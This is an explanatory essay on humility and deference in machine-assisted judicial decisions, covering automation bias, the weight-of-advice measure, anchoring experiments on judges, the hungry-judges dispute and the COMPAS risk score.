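# Technological humility and the biases of human judges: keeping people in charge of machine-assisted decisions

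## What technological humility and deference to machines mean

A judge is about to sentence a man for burglary. The case file holds the charge, a probation officer's report and a letter from the man's employer. The judge also has a computer program's risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the man is to reoffend, based on recorded facts such as age and past convictions. The score puts him in the highest band, but the judge would have guessed lower from the file. In another court, the judge might have a summary of the evidence or a draft judgment from a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can summarise, research and draft. In either case, the judge is the one who signs the sentence.

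"Technological humility" is a loosely used term for one attitude towards that sheet. *Technological Humility in an Age of Ambition*, a student essay by Amin from Georgetown University in Qatar, uses it to warn against the hope that AI will solve climate change and other problems, and does not discuss courts. A working definition for courts and tribunals would be designing, buying and using a decision tool on the assumption that both the tool and its user will err, so that the tool has a limited role, someone checks its output, and a later decision can undo its effects. The ideas behind this definition are older than the phrase, and the writers who developed them disagree about who should be humble.

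### Where the idea comes from

Sheila Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* (2003) is an article about chemical accidents, genetically modified crops and mad cow disease. Jasanoff, who teaches science and technology studies at Harvard, criticized "technologies of hubris", the predictive methods, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, that governments use to reassure the public that a hazard is under control. Jasanoff argued that these methods make their users overconfident by focusing on what is known, and that their claim to objectivity keeps the value judgments they contain out of public debate. Jasanoff also argued that they cope badly with anything outside their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, developed increasingly precise tests that still assumed people are exposed to one chemical at a time. A criminal risk score is the same kind of predictive method, and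 all of these criticisms apply to it.

Jasanoff's remedy was a set of "institutionalized habits of thought" under four headings: framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?). Suppose a court is thinking of buying a program that predicts which defendants will miss their hearings. Under framing, the court would ask whether it needs a prediction at all, or would do better to send people reminders. (Jasanoff remarked later, in *We need technologies of humility*, that risk analysts almost always accept a new technology without questioning why anyone needs it.) Under vulnerability, the court would look at who suffers from a wrong prediction and at what the program leaves out, since Jasanoff complained that risk analysis reduces individuals to statistics and loses their history, place and social ties. Under distribution,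 it would ask who gains, perhaps a county with a crowded jail, and who is worse off as a result. Learning is the hardest of the four here, because the records show a mistake when a released defendant absconds, but not when the judge jails someone who would have come to court.

Jasanoff wanted these questions to complement prediction rather than replace it, and called them "pebbles thrown into a pond". They are good questions for whoever buys the program, but less helpful to a judge who already has the sheet on the desk.

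The philosopher Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) treats humility as a character trait, one of twelve "technomoral" virtues. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* asks whether these are the right virtues and whether they overlap. For Vallor, humility means recognising the real limits of technological knowledge and skill, staying open to surprise, and giving up the faith that new technology must bring mastery. Vallor prefers virtues to rules or forecasts because of what the book calls "acute technosocial opacity". As the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, the effects of technologies are hard to foresee, especially once people combine them, and this weakens an ethics that depends on prediction. But people acquire virtues through practice, which needs feedback, and a sentencing judge seldom finds out whether trusting a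 machine's score was wise.

Researchers in medical AI have tried to build humility into software. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Adibi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on roundtables at a symposium in Vancouver in December 2024. One group described "algorithmic humility" as a design approach that "explicitly acknowledges the boundaries of both human and machine intelligence". A system designed this way has mechanisms to counter both its users' overconfidence and their uncritical acceptance of its output. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar idea with an imaginary hospital system that reads a 78-year-old's chest X-ray. The system puts the probability of fluid in the lungs at 72 per cent, give or take 11, and warns that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

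A court could write parts of the proposal into a contract. The program should attach a calibrated confidence to each prediction, meaning that among the cases it marks 72 per cent, about 72 in 100 turn out positive. It should also detect cases unlike those in its training data and pass them to a person. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues argue for this design without a trial to support it. Leo Anthony Celi, a co-author of *Beyond overconfidence*, also co-chaired the Vancouver roundtable, so the two sources are not fully independent.

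The judicial source is a single sentence by John Roberts, Chief Justice of the United States, who devoted his year-end report on the federal judiciary to AI and wrote that "any use of AI requires caution and humility". The report came out on 31 December 2023, according to U.S. Courts' *Chief Justice Roberts Issues 2023 Year-End Report* (2023). SCOTUSblog tied the phrase to Roberts's worry that AI might invade privacy and dehumanise the law, but his next sentence is about a more mundane problem, an AI application that had invented cases, which lawyers then cited in their briefs. Butterick's *Roberts on AI and the judiciary* reproduces the passage with a sceptical running commentary. Sherman (2024), in *John Roberts' annual report for the Supreme Court*, notes that fake citations had turned up only days before the report in a case involving Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer.

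### The tool, the judge and the pair

Roberts asked for humility about the tool, meaning that its user should act on the knowledge that it may be wrong. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning*, a 2026 article on psychological diagnosis, recommends treating the output as a provisional hypothesis, testing it, and not mistaking "computational confidence" for certainty. For the burglar, this would mean reading "highest band" as a statement about people with similar records, then looking in the file for reasons why this man might differ from them. The right amount of doubt depends on the program. Programs also change fast, so a level of distrust that suited the chatbots of 2023 may be too high for their successors.

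Humility about the judge is a different claim, that human judges also err and are inconsistent. Two judges may give different sentences on the same facts, and experiments on anchoring have found that an irrelevant number can pull a sentence up or down. The natural response to these problems may be more machinery, and the United States has tried a version without computers. Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, recall that the Federal Sentencing Guidelines of the 1980s were meant to reduce disparities between judges through a structured framework that was at first binding. The Supreme Court later made the guidelines advisory in *U.S. v. Booker*, but judges continued to rely on them heavily. Someone who takes human inconsistency seriously can see a risk score, or even automated judging, as a newer form of the same remedy.

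Butterick's commentary dismisses this, asking why we should embrace technologies that "do things as poorly as we do". That objection holds if the machine's errors are as frequent and as harmful as the judge's, but fails wherever the machine does better, and finding out which is true requires measuring the errors of both.

Yet the judge's fallibility can also count against using the machine, because a judge who works with a program must catch its mistakes as well as decide the case. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues call the belief that people can catch AI errors just by staying involved "flawed", since attention lapses under time pressure and fades when a system looks competent. Training may not solve this problem. Medical schools have begun to teach students to appraise algorithmic output critically, but Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, object that such courses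 extend instruction in thinking about one's own thinking, which had already failed to improve diagnostic accuracy. The premise that judges err therefore supports a larger role for software if the errors are in sentencing, and a smaller one if they are in checking the software. An appeal to humility cannot settle which kind of error matters more in a given court.

A fallible judge and a fallible program often fail to make up for each other's errors. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, describes "negative synergy" in decision tasks, where the person and the machine together do worse than the better of them would alone. The review relies on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and on an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who tested whether people with algorithmic help could meet standards of accuracy, reliability and fairness. The help could raise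 accuracy, but the participants did not meet the standards for reliability and fairness.

*Humanwashing* (2026) is less gloomy. It suggests that a system could use the strengths of both people and machines, provided that designers study the many ways of combining them and judge the whole arrangement by its consequences. The two papers differ more in tone than in what they would have a court do, which is to test the judge and the program together. Neither a vendor's accuracy figure for the program alone nor a judge's good record before the program arrived shows how well the two perform together.

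### Too much deference and too little

Automation bias means giving machine output more weight than its reliability warrants. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the concept to studies of airline cockpits in the 1980s and to a 1996 definition by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and Skitka distinguished errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A judge makes an error of commission by detaining a defendant because of a mistaken "high risk" label, and an error of omission by reading a software summary that leaves out a medical report and never asking for the report. Omissions are probably harder to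 find afterwards, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

A 2012 review of 74 papers, which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, described the bias as "fairly robust and generic" across fields. Workload makes it worse. People who have several tasks, or a single task that is hard to verify, rely on the machine even when they do not trust it much. Some evidence suggests that people with too little to do also stop checking.

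On its face, the best evidence from public administration suggests that people don't defer to algorithms more than to other people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands with a total of 2,854 participants, who played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation of a teacher and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the prediction, and others that a person had. People did not follow the prediction more in any of the studies when it came from the algorithm, and in the third, which used civil servants, they followed it less. The news had just been full of a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch tax authorities had used to flag benefit claimants, partly by nationality.

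This design measures the extra deference that the word "algorithm" attracts. Participants in both groups may still have given the score too much weight. In the second study, participants were more likely to go along with a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, is more troubling than uniform deference. An official who shows it overrides the machine's recommendations often enough to look independent but accepts them when they match a prejudice.

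The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, giving machine output less weight than its reliability warrants. The same person can show both failings at different times. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and others, which Kazim and Tomlinson also describe, people initially assumed that an automated aid was reliable. After seeing it err, they distrusted even good aids unless someone explained why the aid might make mistakes. The explanation restored their trust even when the aid did not deserve it, so explaining a machine's errors may not teach people when to rely on it.

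Professional pride also affects how people respond to a machine's advice. Adibi and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians disregarded 20 per cent of an AI system's predictions, although all of those predictions were correct. Participants at the roundtable suggested that accepting the machine's answer can feel like admitting an error. Perhaps so, but clinicians who did not know the predictions were all correct had some reason to reject a few, and doing so was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

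The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following machine output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Counting overrides does not measure this. If a program answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 80 times. A judge who overrides it in 20 cases picked at random will, on average, reverse 16 right answers and correct 4 wrong ones, ending up with 68 right. The second judge looks like the more active supervisor but makes more mistakes. Overrides help only when more than half of them correct the machine's mistakes, so the judge needs some way to spot those mistakes, such as a fact in the file that the program never had.

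### Measuring how far a judge moves

When the output is a number, psychologists have a simple measure of influence, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A judge inclined to give 24 months sees a recommendation of 36 and settles on 30. The judge has moved 6 of a possible 12 months, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the judge had stayed at 24 and 1 if the judge had moved to 36. This measure is undefined when the advice matches the judge's first view, so it cannot show whether the match falsely reassured the judge. It also requires a record of that first view, so it cannot be used when the judge sees the recommendation before forming one.

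It is easy to read a high weight as a sign of weakness, but it is a fault only if the advice is worse than the judge's own view. Imagine that some ideal review would have fixed the proper sentence at 35 months. The judge who moved from 24 to 30 then did well to move and should have moved further. Had the proper sentence been 24, every month of movement was a loss. More generally, suppose that the judge and the machine are each right on average and that their errors are independent, with typical sizes $\sigma_J$ for the judge and $\sigma_M$ for the machine. The weight on the advice that makes the final error smallest (in the usual sense of mean squared error) is

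$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_M^2}$$

If the judge is typically off by 6 months and the machine by 3, the best weight on the machine's estimate is 36/45, or 0.8. If the errors are reversed, it falls to 0.2. If they are equal, it is 0.5, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the error in each. An irrelevant number should get zero weight, which is why experimenters use such numbers when they want to prove bias beyond dispute.

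The assumptions do not hold in real courts. A program trained on past sentences will share some of the judges' errors, so its second opinion is worth less than it seems. There is also no known correct sentence to compare a judge's decision with, whereas predictions of reoffending can be checked, imperfectly, against later records. A researcher can therefore measure how much a judge changed a sentence after seeing the program's advice without knowing whether the judge should have changed it.

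### Why a person decides last

Where the machine's errors are much smaller than the judge's, the formula puts the best weight on the machine's judgment close to 1, so removing the judge would barely reduce accuracy. Legal systems have other reasons to want a person to make the final decision. One is accountability, since a defendant whom a court has wronged can name the judge. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which draws on military ethics, argues that people have a capacity for moral responsibility that machines lack, and that putting people in prominent positions keeps the chain of responsibility intact.

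Judges also give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. Tamez and Symons treat this as central to a judge's role, and they worry that judges who approve opaque output will become less and less able to give reasons of their own. They also raise an objection to their own case, which is that courts already tolerate a good deal of opacity, since judges do not explain every ruling and juries deliberate in secret. They answer that people can still trust the procedure in those cases and identify who is responsible for the outcome. This is reasonable, but the same answer would also apply to a well-audited machine with a named official answerable for it.

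Legislatures often leave decisions to someone's discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and they expect that person to exercise it. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who unreflectively follows an automated prompt may unlawfully "fetter" a discretion under English administrative law, though when they wrote, in 2023, no court had yet applied the doctrine to automation bias. Roberts likewise argued that judges' decisions involve gray areas, and that a sentence can depend heavily on a defendant's shaking hand or quivering voice. Roberts claimed only that most people trust humans more than machines to read such signs correctly, and cited studies of a "human-AI fairness gap" in public perception. Those studies concern what people find fair and do not show that human judges read the signs correctly or get more cases right.

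The last of the usual reasons is dignity, which can mean two things. Many people feel that human dignity entitles someone who may lose their liberty to a hearing by another person, who can understand what the loss means. Tamez and Symons set human dignity aside because no technology can diminish it. They write about the dignity of the judicial office, a standing that depends on conduct and public respect and that judges can lose by becoming overseers of machine output.

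All of these reasons assume that the person really decides. A judge who signs an order without time to read the file gives the public someone to blame but little else. This is human-washing, nominal human review that makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. *Humanwashing* argues that bland talk of a "human in the loop" obscures what the humans in these arrangements do. Jasanoff made a similar observation in 2003 about ethics committees, which governments often brought in at the end of the process to reassure the public. Human oversight, for which European Union law now sets requirements, is a rule or procedure that gives a person the power and duty to monitor, correct or reject a machine's output. A judge with forty files to clear before lunch may have that power and duty but not the time to act on them.

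## Experiments on anchoring in judges

Anchoring occurs when a number or proposal seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it, even if the number or proposal is irrelevant. Englich (2006) describes the best-known demonstration in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of the courtroom research. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, and asked them whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was above or below that number. People who had landed on 65 then gave higher estimates of the actual percentage than people who had landed on 10.

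Few people know that percentage or care about getting it wrong. A judge deciding a sentence has legal training, a statute that limits the range, and a defendant in front of them, so one might expect anchoring to be much weaker in court.

### A motion that was bound to fail

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 United States federal magistrate judges for five biases and published the results in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). To test anchoring, they used an imaginary lawsuit against a delivery company, which Above the Law quotes in full. The company had not maintained one of its trucks, the brakes failed at a traffic light, and the truck hit a freelance electrician. He spent months in hospital and lost the use of his legs. The judges had to decide his compensation, and he had not named a figure.

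Some judges read only these facts. Others also read that the company had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claim did not exceed $75,000, then the minimum for a federal lawsuit between citizens of different states. The man's injuries were obviously worth far more, but these judges had to rule on the request before they set the award.

According to the extract in Buck (2008), the 66 judges who never saw the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000, and the 50 who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, or 29 per cent less. As Buck points out, a result like this gives lawyers a reason to file motions that they expect to lose.

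Judges within each group disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) estimates the effect at *d* = 0.42, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the awards followed a bell curve (damages seldom do, so this is rough), and someone drew one judge at random from each group, the judge who had ruled on the motion would give the smaller award about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

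Some of the reduction may also have a reasonable explanation. By filing the motion, the company was in effect claiming that the electrician's injuries were worth less than $75,000. A judge might reject that claim and still take it as a hint that the case was worth relatively little. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a number that clearly has no bearing on the value of the case.

### Sentencing with loaded dice

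For *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. Each participant then rolled a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, in months, and wrote the total on the questionnaire. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then sentenced the woman as if they were the judge.

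Kahneman reports, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, that judges who rolled a 9 gave an average sentence of 8 months, and those who rolled a 3 gave an average of 5 months.

Kahneman also describes the participants as judges with an average of more than fifteen years on the bench. Englich, who ran the experiment, describes them as junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal courts, and adds that all the sentences they gave were on probation. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years' experience, took part in a companion experiment without dice. They were told that the demand was a random number, but they too gave longer sentences when it was higher. Neither experiment was large, with 52 participants in the dice experiment and 39 in the other, according to Bystranowski and colleagues.

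Afterwards, 79 per cent of the participants who had rolled the dice said that the demand had been irrelevant to their decision. Oddly, the other 21 per cent called it relevant. Englich suggests that they were admitting that it had influenced them, not arguing that dice should decide sentences.

### The anchoring index

Psychologists often express the strength of an anchor as an index, which compares how far apart the answers are with how far apart the anchors were:

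$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{mean answer}_{\text{high}} - \text{mean answer}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

For the dice, the index is (8 − 5)/(9 − 3), or 0.5. An index of 0 would mean that the dice had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that the average sentences differed by 6 months, matching the difference between the rolls. Kahneman gives the averages in whole months, so the true index could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67.

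The index is closely related to the weight of advice, which measures how far one person moves from a first view towards a recommendation. Suppose a participant would have given $x$ months without an anchor, and moves a fraction $w$ of the way from there to the anchor $A$. The sentence is then $(1-w)x + wA$. Because the experimenters assign people to the two anchors at random, the average $x$ is about the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's average sentence from the other's cancels the $x$ terms and leaves $w$ times the gap between the anchors, so the index equals $w$. An experimenter can therefore estimate the weight without recording anyone's first view. But the index describes only the group. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the dice, or that half the participants copied the dice and the rest ignored them.

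Other experiments give somewhat lower values. The teaching site InThinking describes one with 19 young trial judges, who averaged about nine months' experience. They read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 2 or 34 months, and gave average sentences of 18.78 and 28.70 months, for an index of 0.31. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports a version in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded 12 or 34 months. The judges' sentences differed by almost 8 months, for an index of about 0.36. The case of the injured electrician had only one anchor, $75,000, but the average award from judges who saw it was 31 per cent of the way from the other group's average to that figure.

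The index tends to fall as anchors become more extreme, so it makes little sense to compare it across experiments with very different anchors. Three months and nine months are close together, and both are believable sentences for a shoplifter, whereas two months for rape is so low that a judge would give it less credence. The higher index for dice therefore doesn't show that dice have more influence than prosecutors.

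### Why a number might have this effect

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it in steps, stopping at the first value that seems acceptable. The estimate therefore ends up at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. Englich objects that this does not explain the effect of plausible anchors, since nobody would need to adjust them.

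If the explanation is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. The result is a little less damaging to the explanation than the title suggests, because in the first study, which asked for the lengths of rivers, people with a time limit finished in about half the time but did not report feeling more rushed. The researchers still think some form of adjustment is the most promising idea.

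Englich prefers selective accessibility, a theory about memory. According to this theory, a judge deciding whether nine months is too much for the shoplifter considers whether it might be right, and so recalls facts that would justify it, such as the eleven earlier thefts. Those facts are still fresh when the judge chooses a sentence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this by adding a task between the dice roll and the sentencing decision, in which participants classified words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. They recognised the incriminating words faster after a high roll than after a low one. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues cite later experiments by other researchers, which they think falsified this model too.

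A third possibility is that the anchor changes how large or small other numbers seem, without changing the judge's view of the case. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers who ran the $75,000 experiment compare this to the way an adult looks small beside an elephant and large beside a cat. Similarly, a six-month sentence seems lenient after a judge has considered nine months. Bystranowski and colleagues mention a study of injury claims that fits this account, in which a higher demand raised the damages without changing people's opinion of how badly the plaintiff was hurt. They conclude that the evidence favours neither this theory nor selective accessibility, and that each may explain part of the effect.

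The competing explanations of anchoring suggest different remedies. If judges adjust too little from the anchor, giving them more time should help. If they recall one-sided facts, deliberately looking for facts on the other side should help. If the anchor distorts how they use the scale of possible sentences, neither remedy would do much good, and a list of sentences from comparable cases would be more useful.

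### How reliable the experiments are

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. They classed about a quarter of the participants as legal professionals, including 244 law students. The average effect was *d* = 0.58 in comparisons with people who saw no anchor, and 0.91 in comparisons between a high anchor and a low one. They found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. These effects are still substantial, though the correction is uncertain.

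Results vary widely around the averages. In experiments with experienced international arbitrators, all from a single 2017 paper, the effect of a high anchor over a low one ranged from 0.03 to 1.75. The length of the case file may also matter. Files of more than 1,000 words produced somewhat smaller effects than short summaries when the comparison group saw no anchor, but the effects did not differ when high anchors were compared with low ones. Real files are much longer than either, and a judge who has spent a week on a trial has more information than someone who has read two pages at a conference.

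The evidence for random anchors is the most doubtful. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from all fields, finds a large average effect that shrinks or disappears when the anchors are random numbers or when participants have an incentive to be accurate. Englich's review also includes *Subliminal anchoring*, in which Mussweiler and Englich reported that numbers shown too briefly for people to notice could influence their estimates. Two large replication attempts found no such effect.

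The dice experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem in court, although it is the most quoted. It still shows that an uninformative number can influence a sentence. But the numbers judges see at work usually come from someone with a reason to propose them, and there is better evidence for such anchors.

### Anchors in real courts

German and Spanish court files show that judges' sentences tend to follow prosecutors' demands. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because prosecutors ask for more in worse cases, where an unbiased judge would also give longer sentences. To test for anchoring, researchers need a recommendation that is wrong by accident, so that the error is unrelated to the severity of the case.

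In a 2012 study, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl examined errors in the sentencing worksheets given to judges in Maryland. The worksheets use the offence and the defendant's record to calculate an advisory sentence. About one in ten contained a calculation error, so some recommendations were too high or too low. These mistaken recommendations influenced sentences. For drug offences, the direct effect of the recommendation was about half of what the plain correlation between recommendations and sentences would suggest. For violent offences, the result was similar when the error was upward, but judges responded more strongly when it was downward. For property offences there was no detectable effect, perhaps because judges see so many of these cases that they have their own idea of the usual sentence.

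This may not count as anchoring, because a judge who trusts the worksheet and wants to follow state policy will repeat its mistakes without any quirk of memory or perception. Either way, someone else's arithmetic error has changed the defendant's sentence, and the judge has not caught it.

Mark W. Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, suspected that the federal guidelines work in the same way. He was struck that federal sentences had mostly stayed the same length after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *Booker*. Anchoring could explain this, but so could habit or simple agreement with the guidelines. Unlike the Maryland errors, the sentencing totals cannot distinguish these explanations.

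A judge may also carry a number over from one case to the next, and psychological theory predicts two opposite effects. Suppose a judge sentences a murderer to forty years in prison and a burglar the next morning. The burglar will get a longer sentence than usual if the forty years acts as an anchor, but a shorter one if the contrast makes the burglary look minor. There is laboratory evidence for both effects. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments, Engel (2022) cites one in which a single severe case made people judge the remaining cases more favourably.

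Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, looked at 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. For each first-degree murder sentencing, Srinivasan compared the judge's other sentences, before and after, with those of colleagues in the same courthouse who had no murder to sentence at the time. In the ten days after the murder sentencing, the judge's sentences were 97 days longer, or 13 per cent of the average. Over the next ninety days they were still 37 days longer. The increase was 186 days greater for defendants of the same race as the murderer.

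That counts against contrast, at least in Cook County, but it is weaker evidence for anchoring in the strict sense. A first-degree murder sentence in Illinois starts at 20 years, so an extra 97 days covers at most 1.5 per cent of the distance from an average sentence to the supposed anchor, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in the experiments. Murder cases could also affect judges in ways that have nothing to do with a number. Srinivasan acknowledges that the judges may have been angry or frightened, or may have come to believe that violent crime was more common.

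Another worry is that judges have some control over their calendars. If a judge expecting a heavy murder hearing puts off other serious cases until it is over, sentences will rise afterwards because the cases are more serious, not because of anchoring. Srinivasan found slightly more serious felonies in the ten days after a murder sentencing. The analysis adjusts for the class of felony, but it can't adjust for differences missing from the records.

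### The hungry judges

The order of cases is also the weak point in the most famous study of judges' irrationality. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose working day had two breaks for food. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent at the start of each session to close to zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after a break. Many readers concluded that hunger made the judges less likely to grant parole.

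Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the cases did not come up in random order. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each group they usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. These prisoners do worse at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that sensible time management could produce part of the pattern, because favourable rulings take longer and a judge may not want to start a long case just before lunch.

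Tiredness or hunger may well affect judges somewhat. But a fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing within a few hours would be enormous by the standards of psychology, and far larger than the anchoring experiments would suggest. That was a reason to look harder at the scheduling. Srinivasan cites the study among several on irrelevant influences on judges. Other researchers contest some of these studies. Anyone who wants to replace judges with software because hunger affects their decisions needs better evidence than this study.

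### Framing, hindsight and confirmation

*Inside the Judicial Mind* found five biases in magistrate judges, including anchoring. The judges also evaluated the same choice differently depending on whether it was framed as a gain or a loss, and thought an outcome had been more predictable once they knew it had happened. They overrated their own abilities, and they neglected background statistics in favour of the details of a case. They did somewhat better than laypeople on framing and on the statistical problem, but no better on the other three. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits a view one already holds, was not among the five, but Engel's survey describes something close to it. People make sense of a messy case by building a story from the evidence, then reinterpret the evidence to fit the story, and can become partisan while believing they are impartial.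 The survey also describes a study in which professional judges, unlike laypeople, kept their personal attitudes on political issues out of their legal decisions.

### What reduces anchoring

Expertise reduces anchoring slightly, if at all. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople when the comparison group saw no anchor, and 0.84 and 0.94 when it saw a different one. Neither difference was statistically significant. In Englich's experiments, judges who specialised in criminal law were as susceptible as other judges, but more confident in their sentences. Their certainty was unrelated to how far the anchor had moved them, so a judge's assurance that a number made no difference is weak evidence that it didn't.

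Awareness does not seem to be enough to prevent anchoring either. The dice rollers knew where their number came from. Englich cites a 1996 study in which warning people about anchoring did not protect them, and a 2024 replication study by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, reached the same conclusion.

Asking people to argue against the anchor has worked better. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. Experts who first had to give reasons why the price might be wrong were less affected by it, though still affected. The result may not apply to judges, and the exercise was based on the idea of selective accessibility, which has since come into doubt. The remedy could still work for some other reason, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring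 Effects* reports smaller effects where researchers tried to counteract the bias.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether the defence lawyer, whose job is to argue the opposite side, reduces the prosecutor's influence on the sentence. They used a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months. Defence lawyers who read the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None of them reported trying to meet the prosecutor halfway, and some said they had asked for the lowest sentence possible. The researchers then showed each lawyer's recommendation, together with the prosecutor's demand, to a judge or prosecutor acting as the judge. Most of the prosecutor's influence on the final sentence came through the defence lawyer's recommendation.

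In a follow-up by Englich and a colleague, people acting as judges could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones, but they gave similar sentences after both, and the prosecutor's demand still influenced them. When the defence spoke first and asked for one month, it no longer mattered whether the prosecutor then demanded three or nine. Englich concedes that this may only replace one anchor with another, and whether a bias towards the defendant is fairer than a bias towards the prosecutor is not a question for psychologists.

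Adding judges is another option. Engel cites an experiment in which panels made fewer errors than single judges, even when the panels only counted votes. Panels work well against mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but they should help less with anchoring, because three judges who have read the same demand are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### From dice to machines

The classic anchors came from a motion, a prosecutor, a student or a pair of dice, and none was a machine's recommendation. The Maryland worksheet came closest to a program, but people did the arithmetic. A risk score contains some real information, so a high anchoring index would no longer prove a bias. The score is also not a number of months, and anchors have less effect when they measure something other than what the person is estimating. In one experiment that Englich describes, a figure for the height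 of the Brandenburg Gate had less influence on estimates of its width. A language model's draft judgment that proposes 30 months would be much closer to a prosecutor's demand.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts. It concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Someone who had read only the dice experiment would have expected judges to follow the tools much more closely.

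## The COMPAS risk score and the Loomis warning

The best known of these tools is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. A private company, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), built it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. Wisconsin adopted it statewide in 2012. Judges there saw the scores because corrections staff attached them to the presentence report, the background document that a judge reads before sentencing.

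### What goes in and what comes out

Staff fill in COMPAS from the offender's criminal file and an interview. The output lists the offender's needs, such as housing, work or treatment for drug use. It also includes a bar chart that scores pretrial risk, the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent offence, each from 1 to 10.

A high COMPAS score means that the person resembles a group that reoffends often. Wisconsin's guidance explained that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The state expected its staff to disagree with the score in about one case in ten.

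Northpointe treated the calculation as a trade secret. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum:

$$\text{risk} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here each $x$ is a fact about the offender, such as the number of past arrests, and each $b$ is the weight the formula gives that fact. A defendant could see the facts but not the weights. If the report listed twelve arrests and the true number was ten, the defendant could correct it but could not find out whether the two extra arrests had affected the score.

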